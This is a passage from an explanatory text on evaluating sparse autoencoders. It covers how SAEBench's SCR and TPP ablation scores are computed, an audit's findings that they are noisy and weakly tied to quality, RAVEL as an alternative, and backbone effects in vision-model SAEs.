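Specificity is a ratio, so it doesn't measure the size of an effect. A drop of 0.001 has a specificity of 100 if the other outputs change by 0.00001. Specificity also depends on which other outputs the experimenter includes, so the values for the tiny network and GPT-2 aren't comparable.

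### Two SAEBench scores based on ablation

SAEBench is a widely used set of tests for comparing SAEs. Two of its scores, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), also measure whether ablation affects the right target. Both measure the effect on a probe that reads the language model's activations, not on the model's output. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes how the two scores work.

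SCR starts with a deliberately biased probe. Suppose the probe has to recognise doctors, but in its training texts every doctor is a man and everyone else is a woman. It can then get the right answers by recognising gender. The experimenter finds the latents whose average activation differs most between texts about men and texts about women, removes the top N, and tests the probe on texts in which gender and profession are unrelated. The score is

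SCR = (accuracy after removal − biased accuracy) / (unbiased accuracy − biased accuracy),

where the unbiased accuracy comes from a probe trained on balanced texts. If the biased probe is right 65% of the time, the unbiased one 95%, and the biased one 80% after the removal, SCR is 15/30, or 0.5.

TPP uses four professions and a separate probe for each. The experimenter ablates the N latents whose removal most harms one probe. The score for that profession is the drop in its probe's accuracy minus the average drop for the other three. If accuracy falls by 30 percentage points for nurses and by an average of 5 for the other professions, the score for nurses is 0.25. The TPP score is the average over all four professions. Both scores usually use N = 10, though SAEBench reports results for N from 2 to 500.

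### The case for dropping both scores

Chanin, one of SAEBench's creators, advises researchers to stop using SCR and TPP, partly because the scores are noisy. Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds. With ten latents removed, TPP averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010. By Chanin's formula, the TPP scores of two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by about 0.04 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the average score. SCR was steadier, averaging 0.174 with a standard deviation of 0.008.

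Chanin found the second problem by testing SAEs at intervals during training. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as training continued, as if the SAEs were getting worse. TPP fell in all four SAEs with 50 or more latents removed, and SCR fell in two of the four even at the usual setting of ten. A falling score is a warning sign about the test when other measures of quality keep improving, but it doesn't prove the test is bad, because training can improve reconstruction while making some latents less useful.

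For a more direct check, Chanin used artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. Each of the 35 SAEs had 4,096 latents, so Chanin assumed that each would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the similarity of the SAE's directions to the true ones.

| Score | 10 latents removed | 100 removed | 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
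| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features too rare to be learned | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

At the usual setting, TPP scores on the common features were unrelated to SAE quality. Scores on the rare features tracked quality better, even though the SAEs weren't expected to represent those features at all. SCR tracked quality well when the test removed ten latents, but gave worse SAEs higher scores when it removed hundreds. Even with ten, a perfect dictionary made from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When Chanin changed how often the artificial features occurred or how much their strength varied, SCR's correlation with quality ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, though each version had only five trained SAEs.

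The case against TPP is strong, but the case against SCR with ten latents is weaker because a correlation of 0.65 is close to what Chanin found for some versions of sparse probing, a test the audit recommends. Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few latents and measures its accuracy. The most reliable measure in the audit was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

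But sparse probing can't replace an ablation test, as another of Chanin's checks shows. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent was active on the same texts as before but added the wrong vector to the activation. Sparse probing accuracy barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, while SCR fell from 0.208 to −0.002 and TPP from 0.046 to 0.004. Ablation subtracts those vectors, so a test that doesn't detect the shuffling can't show whether removing a latent will have the intended effect.

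RAVEL, another test in SAEBench, may be a better alternative. It changes latents to alter one of the model's predictions, such as a city's country, without altering another, such as its language. Its main score varied by only 0.2% between seeds, improved during training and fell from 0.697 to 0.290 when Chanin shuffled the decoder. However, Chanin couldn't check it against known features, because it needs a real language model, and the SAEBench version works only with Gemma-2-2B.

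### Differences between vision models

In image models, the network under study may affect scores more than the SAE's settings do. In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng used the same ImageNet pictures to train 60 SAEs on five vision transformers, which were the same size but had been trained on images in different ways. They scored the SAEs on seven measures and calculated how much of the variation came from the choice of transformer.

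The backbone explained more than 90% of the variation on three measures and more than 60% on five. The SAE's settings were the largest factor only for reconstruction error. This agrees with the results for VQLC, where switching from RoBERTa to Llama-2 changed the scores far more than switching explanation methods did. A high score on one backbone is therefore poor evidence that an SAE design is better in general. A comparison of designs has to use the same backbone, and repeating it on several backbones would show whether the ranking holds.

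The SAEs trained on four of the five backbones had latents with clear spatial structure. The exception was a masked autoencoder, a model trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, whose SAE latents had no more spatial structure than chance. This could make it harder to justify the choice of where to ablate. If a latent's activations are scattered across a picture, the patch where it is most active may not correspond to any object or region, and removing the latent only there may reveal little about what it does.
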